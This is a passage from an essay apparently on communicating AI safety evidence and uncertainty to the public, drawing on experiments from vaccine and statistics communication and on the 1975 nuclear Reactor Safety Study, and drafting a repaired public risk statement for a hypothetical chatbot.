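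A company with strong evidence and one with weak evidence could therefore lose about the same amount of trust by publishing their ranges. The company with the poisoning chatbot could explain what each end of its range would mean, from no successful attempts a month to about 1,000 before the filter acts. Adding the word "estimated" would achieve little, because people in the online experiments who saw that word or "around" were no more aware of any uncertainty than those who saw a plain figure.

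Anthropic's rating for new kinds of weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", resembles the vague sentence that reduced trust most. Readers might trust this rating less than the other three simply because Anthropic was more open about its uncertainty, even though METR found the evidence for two of those three weak.

Some loss of trust is also appropriate. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't realised a number was uncertain have good reason to rely on it less when they find out. If a format leaves their trust unchanged, it may not have conveyed the uncertainty.

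The averages also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which US officials gave ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25 and 49 per cent of people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 per cent took it as the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a range confused less educated women and reduced their trust, while more educated women accepted it more readily.

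### Informing people can cost agreement

A public statement usually contains more than one number, so researchers have also compared whole messages. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) took persuasive texts based on British government and health service material and rewrote them to follow five recommendations: to inform rather than persuade, give benefits and harms in proportion to the evidence, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

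In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated adults read either the persuasive or the balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines. The balanced text gave trial results and the frequency of side effects, and explained that nobody knew how long protection would last. People trusted the two texts about equally, with scores of 5.39 out of 7 for the balanced text and 5.28 for the persuasive one. The two groups did not differ in their intention to get vaccinated.

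In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about a plan for a new nuclear power station. The balanced text earned more trust than the persuasive one (4.92 compared with 4.70), and people also trusted its unnamed writers more. These effects were small, with a *d* of 0.17 and 0.20. But readers of the persuasive text were more likely to support the power station. The experiment can't show whether the persuasive text increased support or the balanced text reduced it.

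Readers who were sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced texts more than the persuasive ones. Enthusiasts trusted both about equally, although the 14 per cent with the most favourable views of vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more. A company that tests a message on its own customers could therefore miss the benefit of openness, because the people who doubt the company most may not be among them.

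Kerr and colleagues changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of the five recommendations helped. The balanced vaccine text was also nearly twice as long as the persuasive one, though the two nuclear texts were similar in length.

Acceptance and trust diverged more in a larger study, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021), which reported experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read clear information about a vaccine's good or bad features, and others read vague reassurance. Openness about bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

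In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, describes the hesitancy that openness causes as "reason-based". The authorities can still explain why the benefits outweigh the side effects. A communicator can give that answer only if the product really has such benefits.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of this group complained that the messages were incomprehensible, and 61 per cent thought key information was missing. These were people's own explanations of their attitudes, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

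Overconfidence can also damage trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, worded as either certain or uncertain, and then gave them conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further (*d* = 0.34).

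Most of this research supports the view in *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, a November 2025 article, that openness does not undermine trust and may increase it. But "trust" here covers several things. In the experiments, openness sometimes reduced trust in a number, sometimes increased trust in the people behind it, and sometimes made people less willing to do what those people wanted.

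### What people assume when nobody mentions the evidence

A numerical range describes uncertainty about an estimate, but an AI safety case often has the more basic problem of weak evidence behind the estimate. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people learn how good the evidence is, in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*. They adapted a graphic from the medical journal *The Lancet*. The original graphic suggested that eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16 to 5.5 per cent, and described the certainty of this evidence as low.

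In the second of two experiments, 1,191 Americans saw the same percentages, either with no label or with a label calling the quality of the evidence "high" or "low".

| Label | Trust in the information, out of seven | Perceived effectiveness of eye protection, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

The "low" label reduced trust compared with no label (*d* = 0.25), while the "high" label made no significant difference. People who saw no label therefore reacted much as if the evidence were good. The first experiment, with 949 people, had no group without a label but found a similar gap in trust between "high" and "low". It also found that the "low" label made people less inclined to wear eye protection, but the second experiment did not replicate this.

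Readers who aren't told the quality of the evidence may therefore assume that it is good. If people read AI risk ratings in the same way, Anthropic's table benefits from giving no information about the evidence for three of its four ratings. Schneider and colleagues recognise that health authorities may be tempted to keep quiet about weak evidence, but warn that this could be misleading and unethical.

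People in these experiments also reacted to the label rather than the evidence. Those who saw the label "high" trusted the figures more, although the original graphic had rated the evidence as low. Such labels help people judge how much to trust a figure only if whoever chooses them is honest or someone else checks them.

Overstating uncertainty can also mislead people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. In 2025, it changed the text to say that studies had "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, although a large body of research had found no link. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a study led by the psychologist Robert Böhm, tested the effect of the change. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or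 neither. Readers of the new text considered vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar across political affiliations.

The new text also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, so the uncertainty may not have been the only reason trust fell. The researchers want communicators to keep uncertainty in proportion to everything that is known, and the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) stresses that they are not arguing against openness. "Not ruled out", like "no evidence of harm", means little unless readers know how thoroughly researchers have looked.

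### Labels and short summaries for AI systems

In a 2023 study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people, in a sample matched to the census, about certification labels showing that an auditor had found an AI system trustworthy. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers found that labels could ease worries about privacy but were less able to settle doubts about how well a system performed.

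A label backed by a demanding audit ought to raise trust. But the survey did not compare such a label with one backed by a superficial audit, so it can't show whether people would notice the difference. People probably couldn't tell from the label alone, since the two might look identical. The label would then raise trust in a poorly tested chatbot as much as in a carefully tested one, unless the certifier refused to certify the poorly tested one.

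Length can affect trust as well. *Impact Assessment Card* describes an earlier study by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed people without technical training short and long versions of a model card, a standard summary of an AI model. Participants found the long version harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Some readers may have taken length as a sign of careful work, in which case a company could gain trust by making a document longer even if that made it harder to understand.

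Explanations can have a similar effect. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people did tasks with advice from an AI system. When the system also explained its advice, people were more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations increased trust without helping people decide when to rely on the system.

### Testing a message on a strong and a weak case

Bansal and colleagues could detect this problem because they looked at right and wrong advice separately. Researchers testing a message about AI safety can do the same by giving some readers a strong safety case and others a weak one. Suppose readers start with an average trust of 50 out of 100 in a chatbot's safety, and the researchers test two messages about it, A and B.

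| | Trust after reading about the strong case | Trust after reading about the weak case | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Message A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Message B | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |

A company that looked only at average trust would choose message A, which raises it by 20 points. Message B leaves the average unchanged, but only B helps readers tell the two cases apart. Message A adds the same amount of trust whatever the evidence, so that trust is manufactured. The changes in trust under B are a sign of informed trust.

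The two cases for the homework chatbot might have the same headline result of three failures in 2,000 test requests. In the strong case, outside testers based the requests on how pupils write and repeated the tests after the latest update. In the weak case, the supplier's staff reworded 30 requests many times and tested an older model. Message A, which would be identical for both cases, might consist of the headline result, a promise that the supplier takes children's safety seriously and a photograph of a smiling teacher. Message B would explain who wrote the requests, how varied they were and which model was tested.

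Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one message and one case, making four groups. They would be looking for a difference between two gaps, which takes more people than an ordinary comparison. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has *n* people, the standard error of that difference is 25 × √(4/*n*), or 50/√*n*. The standard error must be about 10/2.8 to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, so each group needs 196 people, or nearly 800 altogether. A simple comparison of average trust between two messages would need only about 98 in each group.

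The gap can be misleading in several ways:

- Readers might react to words such as "strong" and "weak" rather than to the evidence, as they did to the labels on the COVID-19 graphic. Researchers could check this by giving some readers the weak case with the confident wording of the strong one.
- The gap might be too large. A message that moved trust to 95 for the strong case and 5 for the weak one would make readers overreact if the real difference were modest. Independent specialists could rate both cases beforehand to provide a rough standard.
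- Trust could be too low for both cases. A message that produced scores of 35 and 5 would have the same gap as message B, but would lead people to reject good evidence.
- Trust in the claim is different from trust in the company. A supplier that openly reports weak tests has given people a reason to doubt its chatbot but also some evidence of its honesty, so researchers should ask about each separately.

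A company is unlikely to discover the problem with message A by accident, because it normally has only one safety case per product. To run the test, it would have to write a deliberately weaker case, or borrow one from another product, and show that its message did not make the weak case look good.

No well-known experiment has applied this test to an AI safety case. Bansal and colleagues' work is close, but it concerned individual pieces of advice rather than claims about a whole system. In public communication, the closest experiments are those by Schneider and colleagues, but they varied only the label and concerned eye protection.

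### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. When he asked students to rate how much imaginary news stories about a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers, stories about failures had a far greater effect than stories about good management. Slovic suggested that bad events are more visible and people give them more weight. He also suggested that people find bad news more believable, and that once they distrust an organisation they avoid the contact that might change their minds. O'Neill similarly observes that untrustworthy conduct gets all the attention, while nobody reports that someone has done their job properly.

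In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, expressing uncertainty as a numerical range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Slovic's claim, if right, gives AI companies a strong motive to hide small weaknesses, but it concerned failures rather than admissions of uncertainty.

In 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon used a British survey about genetically modified food to test whether bad news affects trust more than good news does. Bad news again had the greater effect overall, but people's existing attitudes influenced how they reacted to both. Trust may therefore seem more fragile than it is, because some of the reaction to bad news may come from opponents accepting news that confirms their opinion.

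Labeling the quality of evidence "low" reduced trust by more than labeling it "high" raised it. Slovic would predict this, but people may also have already assumed that the evidence was good, and so learned nothing new from the "high" label. Schneider and colleagues offer both explanations and can't decide between them.

Recent polls on the CDC show that trust can collapse quickly and that it depends heavily on who is judging. In a poll of about 2,200 American adults reported by Scientific American (2026), 34 per cent of Democrats said they somewhat trusted the agency's recommendations, down from 92 per cent a year earlier, while the figure for Republicans rose from 63 to 67 per cent. Many public health experts had criticised changes the agency made during that time, so Democrats may have been reacting to evidence rather than showing that trust is naturally fragile.

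How trust changes over longer periods is less clear. O'Neill told the auditors that polls generally showed public trust declining, but says in her talk on rebuilding trust that there is little evidence of this. Journalists and politicians were already distrusted 20 years earlier, and people still trusted judges and nurses. That trust would be hard to explain if every scandal permanently reduced trust and good conduct hardly restored it.

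It can also be reasonable for trust to fall much faster than it rises. Suppose that half of all chatbot suppliers are honest, and that honest suppliers publish accurate test reports 99 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 80 per cent of the time, since even a dishonest supplier has little reason to lie when the results are good. A parent who learns that one report was accurate should raise her estimate that the supplier is honest from 50 to about 55 per cent. If she learns that the report was false, she should lower it to about 5 per cent, because a false report is much stronger evidence about the supplier's honesty than an accurate one.

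### From vaccines and statistics to AI companies

The findings about how people read evidence probably apply to AI better than those about how people judge its source. Readers who assume that unlabelled medical evidence is good may well assume the same about the evidence for an AI rating, which they are even less able to check. They are also likely to notice that a failure rate has a range without working out whether it is wide.

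The supplier of the homework chatbot could publish a range for its failure rate. Three failures in 2,000 requests give a 95 per cent range of about 0.03 to 0.44 per cent. The experiments on official statistics suggest that publishing this range would reduce trust only a little. No calculation can produce a similar range for whether adults write as children do, so the supplier would have to describe that weakness in words. The experiments suggest that this will lower people's trust in the claim, as it should.

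Catastrophic AI risk involves much more of this second kind of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about past and present facts, such as the number of people out of work, for which statisticians could calculate ranges. Anthropic's sabotage rating concerns events that have never happened and depends largely on judgement. The research on ranges offers little guidance on how people would react if a company honestly explained those judgements.

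The source of the message matters too. Kerr and colleagues didn't tell readers in the 2022 experiments who had written the texts, and the BBC trial used official figures from statisticians whom readers already trusted. An AI company has a financial interest in the conclusion of its safety case. When it admits a weakness, some readers may believe it more because the admission could hurt sales. Others may suspect it is protecting itself from lawsuits or boasting about how powerful its product is. None of the experiments on vaccines and statistics tested these reactions.

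Claims about vaccines are also easier to check for accuracy than claims about AI risk. Böhm and his colleagues could call the CDC's revised text disproportionate because extensive research contradicted it. Experts have no similar consensus on the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the CDC study doesn't give a company good reason to play down its own uncertainty.

Most of the experiments measured trust within minutes of reading, but misplaced trust in a claim about a rare AI harm could last for years, because experience is unlikely to correct it. A reader would have no more reason to doubt a weak safety case than a strong one unless the company or an outside reviewer told her about its weaknesses.

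## Writing the public statement and testing it

The company with the poisoning chatbot has one clean test result, an upper bound and a long list of things it doesn't know. To fit them into a public statement of about 150 words, it has to decide what to put first, how to present the numbers and what to leave for longer documents. Research supports some of these choices much better than others.

### Drafting choices and the evidence for them

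There is little experimental evidence on what to put first, so the writer has to reason from how people read. Many will stop after two sentences, so the writer should use those to explain that the harm can happen and roughly how often. Some readers would rather have a verdict. *Impact Assessment Card* describes a project to summarise an AI system's risks and benefits on a single page. In its focus groups, one member of the public wanted to know immediately how safe a product was and who had certified it, and a developer suggested a star rating. A star rating would give readers a verdict without explaining what could still go wrong.

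Any rating word needs a number in the same sentence. In the Illinois experiment on climate reports, adding the number made misreadings less common but didn't eliminate them. If the company has no number it can defend, it should replace the rating with a description of the judgement, such as "our toxicologists think few people could act on such an answer, but nobody has measured this".

Counts are usually better than percentages. *Impact Assessment Card* cites research in which people with weak numeracy understood "3 out of 10" better than "30%", and absolute rates better than relative ones. A count also makes it harder for the writer to leave out what the number refers to. The denominator should stay the same throughout so that readers can compare figures. For the poisoning chatbot, 1,000 attempts works well. The upper bound is then 10 in 1,000 before the filter acts and 1 in 1,000 afterwards,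 if the filter performs as it did in its own test.

The company should give both ends of the range, because the only single figure the tests produced is zero, which would mislead people. "Fewer than 10 in 1,000" may sound reassuring and "as many as 10 in 1,000" may sound alarming, although they describe the same bound. "Between 0 and 10 in 1,000" is more neutral.

The statement needs a separate line that labels the strength of the evidence and gives a reason for the label, because the eye-protection experiment suggests that readers assume unlabelled evidence is good and take labels at face value. The template in *Impact Assessment Card* has space for risks, safeguards and certificates, but no separate line for how well the risks are understood.

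An icon array is a grid of identical symbols with the affected ones marked, for example 10 squares out of 1,000. Mirta Galesic and colleagues reported in 2009 that such grids helped people understand how much a medical treatment reduced a risk, whether or not they were good with numbers. The company would have to adapt the format, because ten solid squares would suggest that ten attempts had succeeded. It could draw those squares as dotted outlines and label them "possible, not observed". It should also avoid red, which makes people think a risk is greater. Icon arrays are impractical for the rarest harms, because showing one chance in ten million would take 10,000 pages at 1,000 squares a page.

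Finally, the short text can link to a page on the tests and their gaps, which can then link to the safety case. The Nokia Bell Labs researchers who designed the card added a code that readers can scan to open the full report. But few people will follow the link, so the short text must contain anything that could change a reader's decision. Anthropic put its caveat about speeding up less careful developers eighty pages after the summary, too late for most readers to see it.

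### What a true sentence can wrongly imply

A statement can follow all this advice, contain no false sentence, and still mislead people. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people in a conversation normally assume the speaker is cooperating, so they take each remark to be relevant and complete enough for its purpose. If a landlord says that some of the smoke alarms work, tenants will conclude that others don't, although the sentence would also be true if they all did.

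Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, apply Grice's four groups of maxims to conversations about whether an AI system is safe. A writer can turn them into questions about a draft:

- **Quantity:** Does the reader have enough information, and no more than necessary? "None of our 300 attempts succeeded" is too little for someone who wants to know how often real attempts succeed.
- **Quality:** Does the company believe every sentence and have evidence for it?
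- **Relation:** Does each fact bear on the reader's question? "We employ 200 safety researchers" may be true, but readers will assume that it counts as evidence about the chatbot.
- **Manner:** Is the wording clear, brief and orderly, with only one possible meaning? "1 per cent of attacks" fails if readers can't tell what counts as an attack.

Kaas and Habli consider relevance most important and would adjust the amount of detail to the listener's background. In one of their invented dialogues, a hospital patient on a ventilator asks how the doctor can be sure that an AI system will correctly predict when the breathing tube can come out. The doctor replies that there are always risks, that the machine only assists her and agrees with her clinical judgement, and that she is confident it will be right. Kaas and Habli think this is a good answer for someone without medical or technical training.

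The doctor's answer is a poor model for a public statement. The patient asked about errors and still doesn't know how often the system makes them. He may also assume that someone has measured the error rate, when the doctor has told him only that the system tends to agree with her.

The dialogue shows a problem with their use of the maxims. Kaas and Habli assume that the safety claim is true and that the speaker aims to persuade the listener to accept it. On that view, a fact that would make the patient hesitate can seem irrelevant. Someone writing for the public should use the maxims to help readers judge whether to accept the claim.

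In another of their dialogues, which is more useful, a regulator asks whether the same system would perform differently if it didn't use patients' ethnicity, gender and age. The developer admits that nobody has trained such a version. The regulator learns this only by asking a follow-up question, which readers of a printed statement can't do. The company therefore has to anticipate the obvious follow-up questions and answer them in the text.

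### The reactors and the meteorite

Writers often try to explain a small risk by comparing it with a familiar one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) shows how this can go wrong. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a team of about 60 spent three years, and about four million dollars, estimating the risk of accidents at American nuclear power stations. They had to calculate the risk because no commercial plant in the country had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity. Their executive summary included these estimates, all for a single year:

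| Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| The core of a given reactor melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| A core melts at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| An accident at any of 100 reactors soon kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A meteorite kills 1,000 or more people in the United States | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Lightning kills a given person | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| An accident at any of 100 reactors kills a given person | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

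The figures of 1 in 200 and 1 in 5 billion differ by a factor of 25 million, although both describe accidents at the same 100 reactors. The team estimated that 100 reactors running for 30 years would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one core melt, and predicted that most core melts would kill nobody. But the team also drew attention to the match between reactor accidents and meteorites and put both on a chart, so a reader could easily conclude that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a deadly meteorite.

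The comparison with meteorites also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that there were no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other kinds of disaster. Several pages later, they estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. They pointed out that the exposed population would have about 17,000 such cancers a year anyway. They expected an accident that severe to cause fewer than ten early deaths, too few to appear on the chart.

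The two sides of the comparison also rested on different kinds of evidence. Lightning had killed 160 people in the year the team used, whereas no core had melted in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only rates above 3 in 200 per reactor-year, or about 1 in 67. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 was about 300 times lower. It depended on the team's model and may have been right, but the operating record was too short to confirm it.

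After complaints from Congress, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and wanted the commission to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The charts allowed for the nuclear probabilities to be wrong by a factor of five either way.

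Lewis and colleagues were particularly critical of the executive summary, by far the part of the study most widely read by the public and policymakers. The summary didn't convey the full consequences of an accident or emphasize the uncertainty enough, which made it easy to misuse. Readers also couldn't easily check it, because the calculations were very hard to follow through the full report. Extra layers of detail help little if readers can't trace a number from one layer to the next.

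In January 1979, the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. The commission also no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable, but it kept the method and supported its wider use. Harold Lewis had told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a real summary. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some officials at the agency that began the study had wanted to use such comparisons to prove reactors safe.

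By then the overconfidence had spread. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the commission's staff, circulated a survey of how the agency had used the study. The survey found that few licensing decisions depended on the study, but that most of the agency's correspondence on the subject hadn't properly qualified the uncertainties.

None of this proved that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen's team had estimated. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply that drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study probably overstated the risk, and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. But the withdrawal looked like an admission, and within days the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* described it as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy.

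Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, this improved the study's reputation because the team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant causes of a meltdown. People who remembered only the meteorite would have had no reason to expect such an accident.

The commission still allowed its staff to compare nuclear risks with others, as long as they showed the wide range of uncertainty and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below anything that experience has confirmed. An AI company could adopt the same rule. It should also check that both figures cover the same kind of harm, period and group of people. Comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same tests would usually meet these conditions more easily than comparing a chatbot's risk with the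 risk from lightning.

### A misleading statement and a repaired one

In the misleading version below, most of the sentences are true.

> **Your safety comes first**
>
> Our chatbot has passed rigorous safety testing. Our testers tried 300 times to get help with poisoning, and not one attempt succeeded. A second layer of protection blocks 90 per cent of harmful answers. We have seen no evidence that anyone has used the chatbot to poison another person, and we rate the risk as very low. You are more likely to be struck by lightning.

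The repaired version is about 150 words long.

> Our chatbot could help someone poison another person. We think this is rare, and that between 0 and 10 in every 1,000 attempts get past its refusals. A filter then checks the answers. If it works as well as it did in its own test, no more than 1 in every 1,000 attempts will get through. At about 100,000 attempts a month, that could mean up to 100 dangerous answers. Our experts think few users could act on one. Our evidence is weak. In June, our staff made 300 attempts with the filter off, and none succeeded, but real attempts may differ. The filter may also miss more of the answers that get past the refusals than it missed in its test. We did not test attempts by people who keep rewording a refused request, or any version released since June. You can report any dangerous answer with the button beneath it.

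| Misleading wording | What readers may wrongly conclude | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Passed rigorous safety testing" | The chatbot met an outside standard and is now safe | The statement begins with the harm and admits that it can happen |
| "Not one attempt succeeded" | Real attempts never succeed | A range shows what 300 attempts can't rule out |
| "Blocks 90 per cent of harmful answers" | The filter removes 90 per cent of whatever danger is left | The figure after the filter comes with a condition, and the company admits that the filter may do worse |
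| "No evidence that anyone has used the chatbot to poison another person" | Someone has looked for such cases | The sentence goes, because nobody has looked |
| "Very low" | Anything from one chance in three to zero | "Rare" has a number in the same sentence |
| "More likely to be struck by lightning" | The company knows how many people users have poisoned with the chatbot's help | The comparison goes, because the company has no such figure |

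The sentence about lightning breaks Grice's maxim of quality, because the company has no evidence for it. Most of the others break his maxim of quantity, because each leaves out a fact that readers need to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

The repaired version also needs to say that "few users could act on one". Without those words, readers might overestimate the risk by taking 100 dangerous answers to mean 100 poisonings. The statement is a judgement by toxicologists rather than a test result, so the company attributes it to experts.

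Some of what the company knows doesn't fit in the statement, so the page beneath it should explain how the company calculated the range, how varied the 300 requests were and whether the chatbot might have recognised the test. It should also define "weak", for example as meaning that further tests could easily change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### Trying the statement on readers

The people who wrote the statement know what it means, so it is hard for them to notice how others might misread it. Before paying for a large trial, the company can hold think-aloud readings with eight or ten people from the intended audience. The interviewer shouldn't explain anything. If a reader reaches "none succeeded" and says this must mean the problem has been fixed, that sentence needs revising, even if the reader later says the whole text was clear.

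To find out how common a misunderstanding is, the company would randomly assign each person in a larger group to read either the revised statement or the one it would otherwise have published. Everyone would answer the same questions, each with "can't tell" as an option.

| What it tests | Question | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How many attempts did the testers make, and how many succeeded? | 300, and none |
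| Inference | Do the tests show that nobody can get help with poisoning from the chatbot? | No |
| Inference | If real attempts are like the test attempts, could half of them get past the chatbot's refusals? | Almost certainly not |
| Inference | Another company made 3,000 similar attempts on its own chatbot, and none succeeded. Which company has better evidence that success is rare? | The other company |
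| What was not tested | The company released a new version in July. Do the June tests show how safe it is? | No |
| What was not tested | Did the company test people who keep rewording a refused request? | No |

Both groups could get the recall question right, because both statements contain the answer. A trial with only that kind of question might show no difference between the statements. The question about half of all attempts is meant to identify readers who have become so suspicious that they think the tests show nothing.

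Readers of the misleading statement can't know whether the company tested persistent users, so "can't tell" is a sensible answer. "Yes" is the worrying answer, because it means they assumed a test that never took place. The company should report wrong answers separately from "can't tell".

Someone other than the writers should set the questions, unlike in the radon study. To find out whether the statement produces informed trust, the company would also have to show some readers a version based on a weaker safety case.

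### How many readers a trial needs

Suppose that 60 per cent of people who read the old statement answer a key question correctly, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 70 per cent. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is:

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/*n*] = √(0.45/*n*)

By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, which means that the result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For this, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total. The 10-point difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

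0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.45/*n*)

*n* = 2.8² × 0.45/0.10² ≈ 353

The company needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 altogether. If it expects to exclude a tenth of them for not reading properly, it should recruit nearly 800. With only 100 in each group, it would have about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement. It might then wrongly conclude that the new wording made no difference.

The calculation covers one question and one audience. To find out whether the statement works for people with weak numeracy, the company also needs about 350 of them in each group.

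### A one-page card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card*, by Edyta Bogucka and colleagues, reports one of the few experiments on how to summarise the risks of an AI system for the public. The researchers recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public, chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. Each person used a one-page card for one of two hypothetical systems and a full report for the other. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in the supermarket's car park.

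After reading each document, people wrote an email for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed it, either to thank the organisation or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers then scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

| Results for the 105 members of the public | Card | Full report |
|---|---|---|
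| Quality of email, out of 5 | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| Arguments per email | 2.34 | 1.57 |
| Average time | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 63 | 49 |
| Share who preferred it | 70% | 30% |

Developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails with the card. This is good evidence that people can find and use information more easily on a well-designed page than in a long report. It doesn't show that they understood what risk remained.

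Under the scoring guide, emails earned credit for describing the system's use, making a clear recommendation, mentioning risks and safeguards, and being easy to follow. To earn a 3, an email had to mention at least two risks and two safeguards. The card lists risks and safeguards side by side, so someone could copy them without knowing how well the safeguards work. In one email that the researchers rated "good", the writer argued that if a thief tried to use someone else's bank card, "this person will be caught". The email earned a 3 even though the writer treated an uncertain benefit as certain.

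A high score could reflect an understanding of residual risk. The writer of the top-rated email given as an example showed this understanding, rejecting the face-recognition checkout because security updates couldn't guarantee that nobody would steal the data, and urging the company to judge the system by what happens when it fails. But the average score also depends on clear prose and a firm recommendation, so we can't tell from it how many other writers understood residual risk.

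Preference is even weaker evidence, because people who recommended rejecting a system were less likely to prefer the card than those who recommended adopting it. Some may have wanted more detail before objecting, but a company that chose its format by popularity could listen mostly to people who already approved of its product. One member of the public complained that the filled-in boxes on the card had no explanation. The researchers later added ratings of how severe each risk was.

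To measure understanding, the researchers could have asked which risks would remain if every safeguard worked as planned, and which safeguards nobody had tested.

### Testing the people who make the decision

Executives and officials who approve AI systems can misunderstand a safety case too. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way to check for this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They warn that AI tools can now write documents that look coherent, while reviewers have less time to examine them. The existence of a safety case therefore no longer shows that anyone understands it.

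Under their proposal, the person responsible for a decision would write a "Personal Understanding Statement", arguing that they understand enough to make it. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to do five things:

- Trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence.
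- Explain it in their own words.
- Predict what would happen if something changed, such as the way people use the system.
- Challenge the argument by finding plausible objections.
- Revise it, by working out how the case would have to change to support the decision.

A decision-maker, such as a chief executive, may rely on an engineer's analysis, but must record this and explain why the engineer deserves that trust. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. They may not need to know how a particular test works if only its result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption they can't follow, they must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else or hold off on deciding.

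Barrett and colleagues suggest demanding exercises, such as defending the safety case without help from an AI tool, or finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-written analysis. They suspect that the ability to make predictions will be particularly important. The same idea could improve tests of public statements. Asking readers what a new version would mean for the June results reveals more than asking them how many attempts the testers made.

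They also discuss simplifications that aren't strictly true but help people understand, and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The poisoning statement uses one when it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. That may be good enough for a parent who wants a rough idea of the risk, but not for an official preparing for a case where one attacker publishes a method that thousands of others copy.

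The evidence for the proposal is still limited. Four people with different professional backgrounds spent 12 weeks applying it to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI system to write its software. While drafting the statements, they had to admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety analysis themselves. They designed tests for each of the five abilities but did not take them, so nobody yet knows whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a safety case from one who has only read it.

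## Who checks the claim and who judges the risk acceptable

Parents and patients can't spend weeks learning to defend a safety case, as a chief executive can, and even specialists outside the company rarely see its private evidence. Most people therefore have to judge a safety claim by its source. To do that, they need to know who paid the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, what the company removed, and whether the reviewer could publish freely.

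### What readers need to know about a reviewer

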